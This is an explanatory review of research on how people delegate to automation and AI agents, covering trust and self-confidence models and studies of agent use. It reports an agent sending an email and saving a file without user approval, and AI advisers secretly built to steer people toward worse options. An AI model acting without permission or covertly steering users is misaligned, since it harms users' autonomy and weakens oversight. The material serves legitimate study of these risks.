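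Hard barcodes reduced matching accuracy from 93 to 81 per cent and made people slightly worse at dispatching trucks. They did not significantly change how many people chose the alert (60 and 55 per cent in the two versions, p = .26), and participants' confidence in dispatching trucks by hand hardly changed either. Participants may not have noticed that the barcodes were hurting their dispatching, in which case they had no obvious reason to want more help with it.

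Participants who never chose the alert trusted it less and were more self-confident than the others. Those who chose it once gave similar trust ratings to those who chose it both times, but were more self-confident. But participants rated their trust and self-confidence after the choice block, so using the alert may have affected the ratings.

Participants who had first done the task by hand chose the alert more often than those who had started with it (p = .04). The gap between self-confidence and trust was almost the same in both groups (1.00 and 1.03 points), so it can't explain the difference. Patton suggests that starting by hand made the benefit of the alert easier to notice.

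In the second experiment, Patton varied the difficulty of the automated task itself. Fifty people steered a ship among 5, 10, 15 or 20 other ships. One of these was either hunting or shadowing them, and they had to identify it and decide which it was doing. An aid highlighted suspicious ships, but for the last eight trials it was off unless the participant switched it on.

Use of the aid rose from 52 per cent with 5 ships to 63 per cent with 20 (p = .03). The evidence is weak, because the difference across all four difficulty levels was not significant (p = .13). The aid also became less accurate as the number of ships rose. It highlighted the hostile ship at the end of 89 per cent of trials with 5 ships and 62 per cent with 20. This may have discouraged people from using it on the harder trials, which would have hidden part of the effect of difficulty.

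People's performance without the aid was uncorrelated with how often they chose it (r = .007). Neither trust alone (r = .25, p = .08) nor trust minus self-confidence (r = .27, p = .06) was significantly related to use, although Patton also counts this experiment as support for Lee and Moray's account.

The third experiment provides the clearest example of equal trust with unequal use. Patton analysed data from 86 people, who did the same task with 2, 15 and 28 ships. One group chose whether to use the aid with 2 ships and then with 15, and the other with 28 and then with 15:

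| Ships | Trust | Self-confidence | Use of the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.20 | 3.31 | 45% |
| 15, after 2 | 3.21 | 2.43 | 70% |
| 15, after 28 | 3.34 | 2.31 | 83% |
| 28 | 3.49 | 2.17 | 83% |

(The dissertation's text gives 73 and 80 per cent for the two groups with 15 ships.) When the number of ships rose from 2 to 15, participants' ratings of trust did not change, but their self-confidence fell and their use of the aid rose by more than half. A researcher who measured trust by the share of trials in which participants used the aid would have wrongly reported a large increase in trust.

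Patton expected the same 15-ship task to feel harder to the group that did it after 2 ships than to the group that did it after 28, but the groups rated its difficulty similarly (3.97 and 4.15, p = .36). The experiment therefore can't show whether making a task feel harder, with nothing else changed, leads people to use more automation.

Trust and self-confidence both predicted use in a regression that also included perceived workload and perceived difficulty. Perceived workload did not, although it rose along with use between 2 and 15 ships and, according to the dissertation's abstract, influenced use. When Patton added the number of ships to the regression, self-confidence still predicted use but trust no longer did.

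That last regression gives a rough idea of why use of the aid rose from 45 per cent. Each extra ship added 0.06 to the log odds of using the aid, so 13 more ships would raise use to about 64 per cent if self-confidence stayed the same. Each point of self-confidence lost added 0.45, so the actual fall of 0.88 points would raise use further, to about 73 per cent. The number of ships therefore seems to have mattered more than the loss of self-confidence, perhaps because following many ships by hand is hard work, although the workload ratings don't confirm this explanation.

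Across all conditions, the difference score (trust minus self-confidence) correlated with use at .32, self-confidence alone at −.28 and trust alone at .12. The difference score explained about 10 per cent of the variation in use, only slightly more than the roughly 8 per cent explained by self-confidence alone.

### One AI and three tasks

Biswas and colleagues provide a better test of delegation, because their participants had to choose before seeing the AI's answer. The participants, all adults in the United States, received £2.25 plus a performance bonus of up to £3. They did the grammar, travel and picture tasks in random order. The experimenters wrote the AI's answers in advance, which fixed its accuracy in each task.

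The joint regression described earlier included belief in the AI's accuracy and self-confidence as separate predictors on the same scale. Their coefficients were 1.92 and −1.54, with standard errors of 0.32 and 0.34, so the two effects could easily be equal in size. If both ratings rose by 20 points, the chance of delegating would rise only from 50 to about 52 per cent. These results fit Lee and Moray's account well, and using the difference between the two ratings instead would have changed the results little here.

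The paper's descriptions of the self-confidence result conflict. According to the introduction, self-confidence did not predict delegation once the analysis included beliefs about the AI, but a summary table lists the effect as robust only when those beliefs were included. In the regressions, people with greater self-confidence delegated less whether the beliefs were left out (coefficient −1.12) or included (−1.54). The effect was probably weaker without them because people who thought highly of themselves also tended to think highly of the AI, which made them delegate more.

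Participants delegated some tasks more than others even when they believed the AI was equally accurate at them. In a regression that held this belief constant, the log odds of delegating were 0.81 higher for travel planning than for grammar, and 1.18 higher for picture questions than for grammar. Someone who believed the AI was equally accurate at all three tasks and delegated 40 per cent of the grammar trials would be expected to delegate about 60 per cent of the travel trials and 68 per cent of the picture trials.

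This regression did not include self-confidence, so participants may have delegated the grammar task less because they thought they were better at it. They may also have delegated travel planning more because planning a day's travel takes more work than deciding whether a sentence is correct. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that they did not make the tasks equally difficult, and their data can't separate these explanations.

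Among people with the same belief about this AI's accuracy, those who were generally more ready to trust automation were also more likely to delegate. Each additional point on a five-point measure of this readiness was associated with odds of delegating about 1.3 times as high. This resembles the individual biases in the pasteurisation plant.

### What people brought from the previous task

How much a person delegates in one task can also depend on which task came before it. As described earlier, participants' ratings of the AI at the end of one task were linked to their ratings at the start of the next. Experience in one task may have changed their expectations for the next, or some people may just be optimistic about AI in every task.

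When Biswas and colleagues compared each participant only with themselves, the association almost disappeared (0.4 points for every 10, instead of 3, p = .41). But this test is biased towards finding no carryover, because each person moved between tasks only twice. Someone who starts the second task with an unusually high rating will tend to finish it with a high one too. Their starting rating will then probably fall between the second and third tasks, after their finishing rating rose between the first and second. This pattern can cancel out real carryover.

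The random order of the tasks allows a better test. Participants gave higher ratings at the start of a task if the AI had been more accurate in the previous one. The coefficient was 0.088, so following a task with 90 per cent accuracy instead of 30 per cent raised the starting rating by about 5 points. Experience therefore carried over, but only slightly. In the joint regression, a 5-point rise would increase the chance of delegating from 50 per cent to only about 52 per cent.

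Slow learning within a task probably matters more. If someone expects an AI to be right 60 per cent of the time, as firmly as if they had already watched it for ten trials, and it gets three of the next ten right, Bayes' rule would lower their estimate to 45 per cent (9 right out of 20). People in this experiment typically updated about half as much, which would leave the estimate at 52 or 53 per cent. A control share measured over only ten trials therefore partly reflects what people expected before they started, and two people who give the AI the same rating at the end may have delegated different amounts during the task.

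### A model of the choice

A simple model can show how these influences combine:

log odds of delegating = a + V(1.92T − 1.54S) + W + C

T is the person's belief in the AI's accuracy and S is their self-confidence, both from 0 to 1. V is the stakes, set to 1 for an ordinary task. W is the push towards delegating from being busy with other things, and C is the push from the effort, time or money needed to do the task by hand. The starting value a covers everything else, including the default mode and any reluctance to give up decisions, such as the control premium measured in paid choices.

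The weights for T and S come from Biswas and colleagues, but the rest of the model is an illustration. Stakes multiply the comparison between the AI and the person because accuracy matters more when a mistake costs more, while the effort of doing the task stays the same. With a set to 0, the model gives these control shares for made-up tasks:

| Task | T | S | V | W | C | Expected control share |
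|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreading a note | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Planning a trip | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.84 |
| Planning a trip with a less trusted AI | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| The same, by a confident planner | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| The same, with three times the stakes | 0.4 | 0.8 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.43 |

The first two rows have the same trust, but the control share is 0.53 for proofreading and 0.84 for planning a trip. In the third row, trust is much lower than for proofreading, but the control share is still higher. Anyone who ranked the tasks by control share would wrongly conclude that this person trusts the AI more with trips than with proofreading.

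The Army aviators delegated resource management far more often than communications, but that doesn't show that they trusted the automation more with resources. Researchers can't use raw control shares to compare trust or willingness to delegate across tasks or papers unless the other influences on delegation are similar.

Higher stakes can also increase delegation. In the model, this happens when the person thinks the AI is clearly better than they are. Hüholt and Szech found that people were more likely to delegate to the AI when a donation was real than when it was hypothetical. So a researcher who raises the stakes to make an experiment more realistic can't assume that people will become more cautious about the AI.

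The model treats each choice as new, although people often stay in their current mode. It also treats workload and effort as separate, although being busy can make the same task feel harder. Under the model, people who completely distrust the AI can still delegate to it if manual work is burdensome enough, which is unlikely when a mistake could hurt someone.

### Making the comparison fairer

Researchers can start by having everyone do part of the task without the AI, as Patton did. People's accuracy on the trials they choose to keep is not a good substitute, because they probably keep the ones they find easy, which would make them look better at the task than they are.

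Unaided performance can't replace a self-confidence rating. In the experiment with 2 to 28 ships, the two correlated at only .34. Someone who is poor at finding hostile ships but thinks they are good at it will act on that belief. With both measures, a researcher can distinguish people who refuse help because they don't need it from people who refuse it because they are overconfident.

The effort of manual work is harder to equalise. An experimenter could make delegated trials last as long as manual ones, so that nobody delegates just to finish early, but waiting for an AI is still less tiring than planning a trip. It may be better to vary a charge for manual work, with some participants paying nothing and others 5 or 10 cents. The difference in control shares between these groups shows how strongly the charge affects the choice in that task.

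Experiments should also vary the default mode. For example, half the participants could start each trial with the AI in control and half with themselves in control. If the AI's share is 0.70 in one group and 0.40 in the other, the starting mode made a 0.30 difference, and neither figure alone is a good measure of willingness. The gap may widen over time if people can judge the AI only while it is working. In Gao and Lee's simulations, operators who had taken over from faulty automation were slower to return to it after it recovered if they could not watch it while working by hand. Participants who start in manual mode could similarly miss evidence that would persuade them to delegate.

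Biswas and colleagues always paired grammar with the least accurate AI and picture questions with the most accurate, so a difference in delegation could come from the task or from the AI. They could have rotated the pairs, giving some people an AI that was 90 per cent accurate at grammar and others one that was 30 or 60 per cent accurate. They argue that each person had to experience several levels of accuracy to show whether beliefs carry over, but everyone would still have experienced all three levels with rotated pairs. Some of the pairs would have been less realistic, but the experiment could then have shown whether people delegate less grammar than travel planning when the AI is equally good at both.

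## Measuring delegation to AI agents during longer work

People who ask an AI agent to analyse a dataset and write a report usually don't know exactly what they are handing over, unlike people who decide trial by trial whether to answer a grammar question or leave it to an AI. After one instruction, the agent may run hundreds of commands, and in some of them it will make choices the person never thought about. A log of handovers would record all of this as a single entry.

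Counting the agent's actions doesn't measure delegation very well, because renaming a file and choosing which outcome to measure each count as one action. Anthropic's economic research on its coding agent, Claude Code, found that people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it. Someone who wants a web page may still make most of the decisions they care about under this arrangement. But in a statistical analysis, the method the agent chooses can determine whether there seems to be an effect.

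People also differ in how much they check the agent's work. According to *Anthropic Measures AI Agent Autonomy in Real-World Use* (2026), which summarizes an analysis of millions of Claude Code interactions, experienced users give the agent more autonomy and also actively monitor it. Two users who let it run for an hour without interrupting could have the same control share, even if one read the output as it appeared and the other was away from the screen.

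Control can also pass to the agent without anyone deciding to hand it over. Suppose a manager asks whether a training course raised sales, and the agent measures sales per employee instead of sales per shop. The log would look the same whether the manager approved the report without realising there was a choice, or noticed the choice, read the agent's reasons and agreed.

### An agent whose opinions came from a coin flip

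According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) tested this assumption in a randomised trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect. Participants used Claude Code for about an hour to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative's board wanted to know whether to extend an advisory service to all farms or close it, and needed the service to raise productivity by about 3 to 4 per cent.

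Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the decisions participants had to make. The last was the recommendation to the board. The other four were analytical, and each had two defensible options:

- **Outcome:** crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost.
- **Method:** comparing how enrolled and other farms changed over time, or comparing their levels with statistical adjustments.
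- **Farms:** only those enrolled in the service, or the whole membership.
- **Weighting:** every farm equally, or in proportion to production.

For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. Participants did not know this. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for its side, not to falsify data, and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

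Participants chose the option the agent favoured in 86 per cent of the analytical decisions. When the agent disagreed with a position they had already taken, they switched 60 per cent of the time, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026). That was 53 percentage points more often than when the agent agreed with them.

KIberblick points out that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. This makes the plan a weaker safeguard, but an effect this large is unlikely to depend on small choices in the analysis.

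### What random assignment adds

Without the coin flips, the 86 per cent would be hard to interpret. Suppose 80 per cent of analysts prefer yield per hectare when they work alone. An agent that always recommended yield per hectare would match 80 per cent of their choices without influencing anyone. If a coin sets the agent's view, half of the analysts hear the case for each option, and an agent with no influence would match this share of their choices:

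(0.5 × 0.80) + (0.5 × 0.20) = 0.50

The result is 0.50 whatever the analysts prefer, so anything well above half is evidence of influence. Herdagdelen and colleagues measure it by comparing the two groups:

effect of the agent's lean = share choosing option A when the agent favours A − share choosing A when it favours B

If 86 per cent follow the agent whichever option it favours, the effect is 0.86 − 0.14, or 72 percentage points, which matches the reported figure. Assuming that nobody chose an option just to oppose the agent, the agent's preference determined about 72 per cent of the analytical decisions. In the other 28 per cent, participants would have made the same choice whichever option it favoured.

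A handover log would not record this deference, because the analysts were in charge of the report and could have chosen differently each time. A trust rating probably wouldn't reveal it either. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that neither trust in AI, expertise nor experience reliably changed how far participants deferred. But only about 28 of the 200 decisions went against the agent, so the trial could have detected only a strong link between these factors and deference.

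The participants' own accounts also revealed little. When they explained their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. That seems right, but the 15 per cent does not measure how many people were aware of the influence, because people who have to justify a statistical method normally give reasons for it without saying where they heard them.

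The final recommendation shows why researchers can't treat all decisions alike. The agent's lean on the recommendation itself had an effect of only 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = .069). But its leans on the analytical decisions alone predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations to extend or close the service, compared with 61 per cent from always guessing the more common one. Each analytical choice could move the estimated benefit by several percentage points, enough to carry it past the board's threshold. An analyst could therefore decide independently what to recommend and still reach the recommendation favoured by the agent's leans, which were set by coin flip.

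This may be why more than half of the participants rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and they may have been right about that last step. The 82 per cent figure is less reliable than the 86 per cent figure because it comes from an exploratory analysis and leaves out participants who recommended a compromise, such as a one-year trial.

### Why deference is not willingness to delegate

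The analysts followed the agent's view on 86 per cent of the analytical decisions, but they could consider its arguments before choosing, so this doesn't mean they would have let it decide alone. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the agent persuaded the analysts or they just went along with it. Going along also risked little, since both options were defensible. An analyst who doesn't care how the farms are weighted might accept the agent's suggestion but refuse to let it decide anything it could get wrong.

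Researchers could test this by asking participants at the start which of the four decisions they want the agent to make. Someone who wants to choose the outcome measure but then accepts the agent's choice has deferred on a decision they were not willing to delegate. Researchers could also tell half of the participants about the coin flips. If that half followed the agent much less than the others did, the others were probably treating its view as expert judgement and not just weighing its arguments.

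The analysts had some reason to defer to the agent. IT之家 reports that 6 per cent of the analyses done with the agent had serious flaws in the method or code, compared with 55 per cent of those done without it. The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without. Only 11 people worked without the agent, all by choice, so the comparison is poor evidence of how much it helped. But someone who has just watched an agent write good code may assume it is also good at choosing outcome measures.

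People may rate an AI highly even when following its advice makes them worse off. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people rated options in financial or emotional scenarios before and after consulting an AI adviser. Two of the three advisers were secretly designed to promote a worse option, and they shifted preferences by up to 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios. In those scenarios, 87 and 79 per cent of participants still called these two advisers helpful, compared with 97.5 per cent for the neutral one. The lower ratings could alert a researcher who compared all three advisers, but a researcher who tested only one would find 87 per cent reassuring.

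### Watching twenty professionals work

Researchers can also measure delegation in longer work by observing people as they work. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, recruited 20 professionals at a large technology company: five each of data scientists, designers, product managers and software engineers. Participants had 30 minutes to build a prototype that predicts which employees will leave a company. They used an AI coding agent and said their thoughts aloud.

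The task was easy to get wrong because the dataset did not record who had left, so participants had to create a stand-in for leaving. If they gave the agent only the task description, it tended to build the stand-in from the same variables it then used to predict it. For example, it might label people who attend few meetings as leavers and then "predict" leaving from the number of meetings. Such a model appears more than 90 per cent accurate but predicts nothing useful.

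Two researchers used screen recordings, transcripts and prompt logs to rate how much of the decision-making each participant kept, from H1 (the agent works autonomously) to H5 (full human involvement). Their agreement was .65 on weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones and where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They resolved their differences by discussion.

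A single rating for a session can't show that someone planned carefully and then let the agent finish alone. Raters who watch a whole session also see how the work is going, which may influence how involved they think the person was.

Before the task, participants answered two questions about trusting AI and two about how comfortable they would be delegating to it. Ma and colleagues combined the answers into one "AI-delegation trust" score, so a high score could come from either trust or intended delegation.

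Participants who kept more of the decision-making finished less of the notebook (a rank correlation of −.59) but understood it better (.73). The main ways of working show the same trade-off:

| How participants worked | People | Completeness | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned by pasting in the task description | 9 | 82% | 51% |
| Planned by exploring the data and dividing up the task | 5 | 18% | 65% |
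| Left the coding to the agent | 13 | 68% | 52% |
| Steered the coding themselves | 6 | 27% | 62% |

Ma and colleagues conclude that participants who delegated more were also more likely to produce invalid solutions, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on completeness. The differences in validity are only 10 to 14 percentage points, and the significant correlations they report for observed delegation are with completeness and understanding. Graders also skipped any validity question that didn't apply, and a notebook without a model can't contain the circular error, so people who worked slowly by hand had fewer chances to lose marks. Among the 15 participants who did build a model, 11 made the error and none of them noticed it.

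The trust score predicted how confident participants were in the notebooks afterwards (.68), but not how complete or valid the notebooks were.

Participants also rated their involvement in their usual work on the scale from H1 to H5. Of the 12 with less data-science expertise, seven reported more involvement than the researchers observed, and none reported less. One designer chose H4 but sent the agent only two prompts, the first containing the whole task description, and the researchers rated the session H2. The designer completed every part of the notebook but scored zero on understanding it. Not all of the gap is overclaiming, because someone can be closely involved in their own job and still leave an unfamiliar task to an agent.

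With 20 participants, the study can show that such sessions happen and suggest why, but it can't measure a correlation precisely. The 95 per cent confidence interval around −.59 runs from about −.2 to −.8. The study also can't separate trust from expertise, because the two correlated at .51 and only one participant had high expertise and low trust.

Participants chose how much to delegate, and those with less expertise tended to delegate more. Some of their mistakes may therefore have come from inexperience. The study also set a time limit, whereas job applicants had several days for the original version of the task. With more time, the participants who steered the agent closely might have finished as much as the others. Ma and colleagues describe their findings as a source of hypotheses.

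### When students wanted the agent to ask first

People may be happy to let an agent do one thing without asking but not another. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students do five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. After each task, the students rated several aspects of it from 1 to 5:

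| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email without showing it to the students first, and all 20 mentioned this as a concern. Students wanted approval least for the assignment check, although the researchers had classed it as the task with the highest stakes. In that task, the agent only told them which file to submit, so they could check its answer before acting on it.

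Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for cases where people think the agent did well but regret that it acted without their permission. One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have waited for someone to review it. A handover log would record the sending as delegated, which overstates what the student was willing to hand over. Eight students were also surprised that the agent had saved their schedule to a file without telling them, so they had no chance to decide whether to allow it.

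The evidence for regret is weaker than this agreement among students suggests. After every task, the students had to name its most confusing or risky aspect, which invites complaints even from satisfied students. The email also had the lowest success rating, so its quality may explain some of the distrust. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks differed in several ways. Students may have minded because an email can't be unsent, because a professor would read it, or both.

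The students were also told to use the agent, so the study doesn't show what they would have delegated by choice. It does give researchers a reason to log actions separately if they affect other people or can't be undone.

### Recording scope, oversight and recovery together

Chiatti and colleagues, whose own study measured only intended delegation, propose a way to record enacted delegation while the work is in progress. Their "enacted delegation traces" have three parts:

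- **Scope:** how much of the task the person gives the AI, and how central that work is to the result.
- **Oversight:** what the person does to check the AI's work, such as inspecting the evidence, revising the output or verifying it independently.
- **Recovery:** whether the person notices a problem, interrupts or reverses the AI's work and takes back control.

Researchers would also record the time pressure, how competent the AI seems and what is at stake, and would occasionally ask about trust.

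A made-up log shows how this could work. Leila, who works for a bus company, asks an agent to clean a year of passenger counts, choose a forecasting method, run the forecast and write a memo. Leaving out her instructions, the log reads:

| Time | Who acts | What happens | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00–9:10 | Agent | Cleans the data but drops all Sundays by mistake, chooses a method, runs the forecast and writes the memo | 12 |
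| 9:11 | Leila | Opens the cleaning code | 1 |
| 9:13 | Leila | Compares the daily totals with the original file and finds that Sundays are missing | 1 |
| 9:15 | Leila | Corrects the code by hand | 1 |
| 9:16–9:19 | Agent | Reruns the forecast and updates the memo at her request | 4 |
| 9:20 | Leila | Compares the new forecast with last year's figures | 1 |

Her colleague Marcus gives the agent the same task, and it makes the same mistake. He changes the memo's title, font and date, asks the agent to shorten the text, which takes it four actions, and sends the memo to his manager. In both logs, the agent takes 16 of the 20 actions:

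| | Leila | Marcus |
|---|---|---|
| Control share | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Scope | All four parts, then takes back the cleaning | All four parts |
| Oversight | Checks the cleaning and the forecast | None |
| Recovery | Finds the error three minutes after the agent finishes and corrects it two minutes later | None |

The control share counts Leila's correction and Marcus's new font equally. The trace shows that they handed over the same work but only Leila supervised it. Chiatti and colleagues argue that someone who delegates a lot and recovers in time may be overseeing the AI better than someone who delegates little and never checks its work.

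Neither Leila nor Marcus examined the forecasting method. It appears in the trace only because the researcher listed it as one of the four parts of the task. The agent also had to decide how to treat public holidays, but nobody had listed that choice, so the trace has no record that control over it passed to the agent.

Chiatti and colleagues have not yet implemented or validated their proposal. They suggest starting with students who watch recorded lessons and answer questions under time pressure. The students could ask the AI to find a passage or draft an answer, but would remain responsible for what they submit.

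### Difficulties with the proposal

Researchers who want to compare people on a single scale would have to decide how much each part of the trace counts. Suppose a third colleague, Nadia, delegates only two parts of the task and checks neither. A simple score might subtract checking from scope, with a weight w:

delegation score = parts delegated − w × parts checked

Leila scores 4 − 2w and Nadia scores 2, so Leila has delegated more if w is below 1 and less if it is above 1. We cannot determine the right value of w from the logs. Chiatti and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the parts separate, but then we often cannot tell who delegated more.

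Recovery can be measured only when something goes wrong. If the agent had kept the Sundays, Leila and Marcus would both have had a blank entry for recovery. Experimenters can plant errors, but the result then depends on which errors they choose. In a separate exercise without AI, Ma and colleagues asked participants to look for flaws in a notebook. Seventy per cent noticed that the analysis had wrongly left out a group of people, but nobody noticed that near-zero correlations were interpreted as negative in the text.

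Some checking does not appear in software logs. Leila might have noticed the missing Sundays while reading the memo, or a colleague might have mentioned them on the phone. Logs can also include checks that achieve nothing. One designer in the think-aloud study kept reading the agent's output while admitting, "I don't understand it and cannot really pick out issues". Two other participants had AI agents check the work, finished the whole task and missed the circular error. A researcher could code this use of agents as oversight or as more delegation. Having people think aloud reveals some unlogged checks, but may also make them more careful than usual.

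A log detailed enough to show what someone checked may also contain their documents, messages and mistakes, and an employer could use it to rank staff. Recording only the type of each event would protect the contents, but researchers couldn't tell a careful check from a glance. Pochampally and colleagues used made-up documents to avoid exposing students' real data, but people may check less carefully when the files aren't theirs.

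Even a complete trace would have missed most of the deference in the farm trial. An analyst who read the agent's case for yield per hectare, considered it and agreed would seem to have supervised the agent well, with no error to recover from. Only assigning the agent's preference by coin flip could show that this preference had determined the choice. Researchers could combine the two methods by randomly assigning the agent's preferences in a task with full traces, then testing whether those preferences sway people less when people check the agent's work more.
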